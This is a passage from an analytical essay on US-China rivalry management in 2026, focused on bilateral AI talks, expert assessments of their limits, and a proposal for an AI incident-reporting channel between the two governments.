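Up to early December, the two governments appear to have been trying to manage their rivalry. They want to avoid a crisis that neither intends, which is mitigator logic, and they say openly that they will keep competing. On trade, they have extended their truce and kept some of its terms. On AI, they have agreed mainly to keep talking, and no step has yet required either government to put an important interest under the other's control.

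Some American and Chinese experts expect little more at this stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In his view, Trump is willing to talk partly because he is sure the United States is ahead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks when they are most needed.

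Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Trump and Xi in 2026. But he warned against "excessive illusions", since no summit would change America's decision to compete with China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, leading Chinese AI advisers opposed calls from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow AI down, but favoured working with the United States on safety. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that one of them, Gong Ke, compared AI to civil aviation, where companies must report accidents and planes keep improving. An incident channel could fit this view because it would not require China to slow its AI development.

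The argument for modest channels is that rivals can build trust by starting with something easy, finding out whether the other side keeps its word, and then trying something harder. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, makes this case for farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that easy results can build mutual trust. But attending talks is not a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a government planning to race to superintelligence could attend every round.

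Like the present talks, the Geneva talks were a modest beginning, and more than two years later the two countries had to begin again. The change of president may have been to blame, and the present talks may be just as vulnerable to one. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." He has two years left in the White House, and many Democrats in the Congress that meets in January want stricter chip controls.

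Even so, a government can use a small channel to share news it has reason to keep secret, as when Argentina told Brazil about its uranium enrichment before announcing it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for one government to report an embarrassing incident that the other had not discovered. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could make such a report more likely by agreeing on which incidents to report and promising not to punish a government for reporting one.
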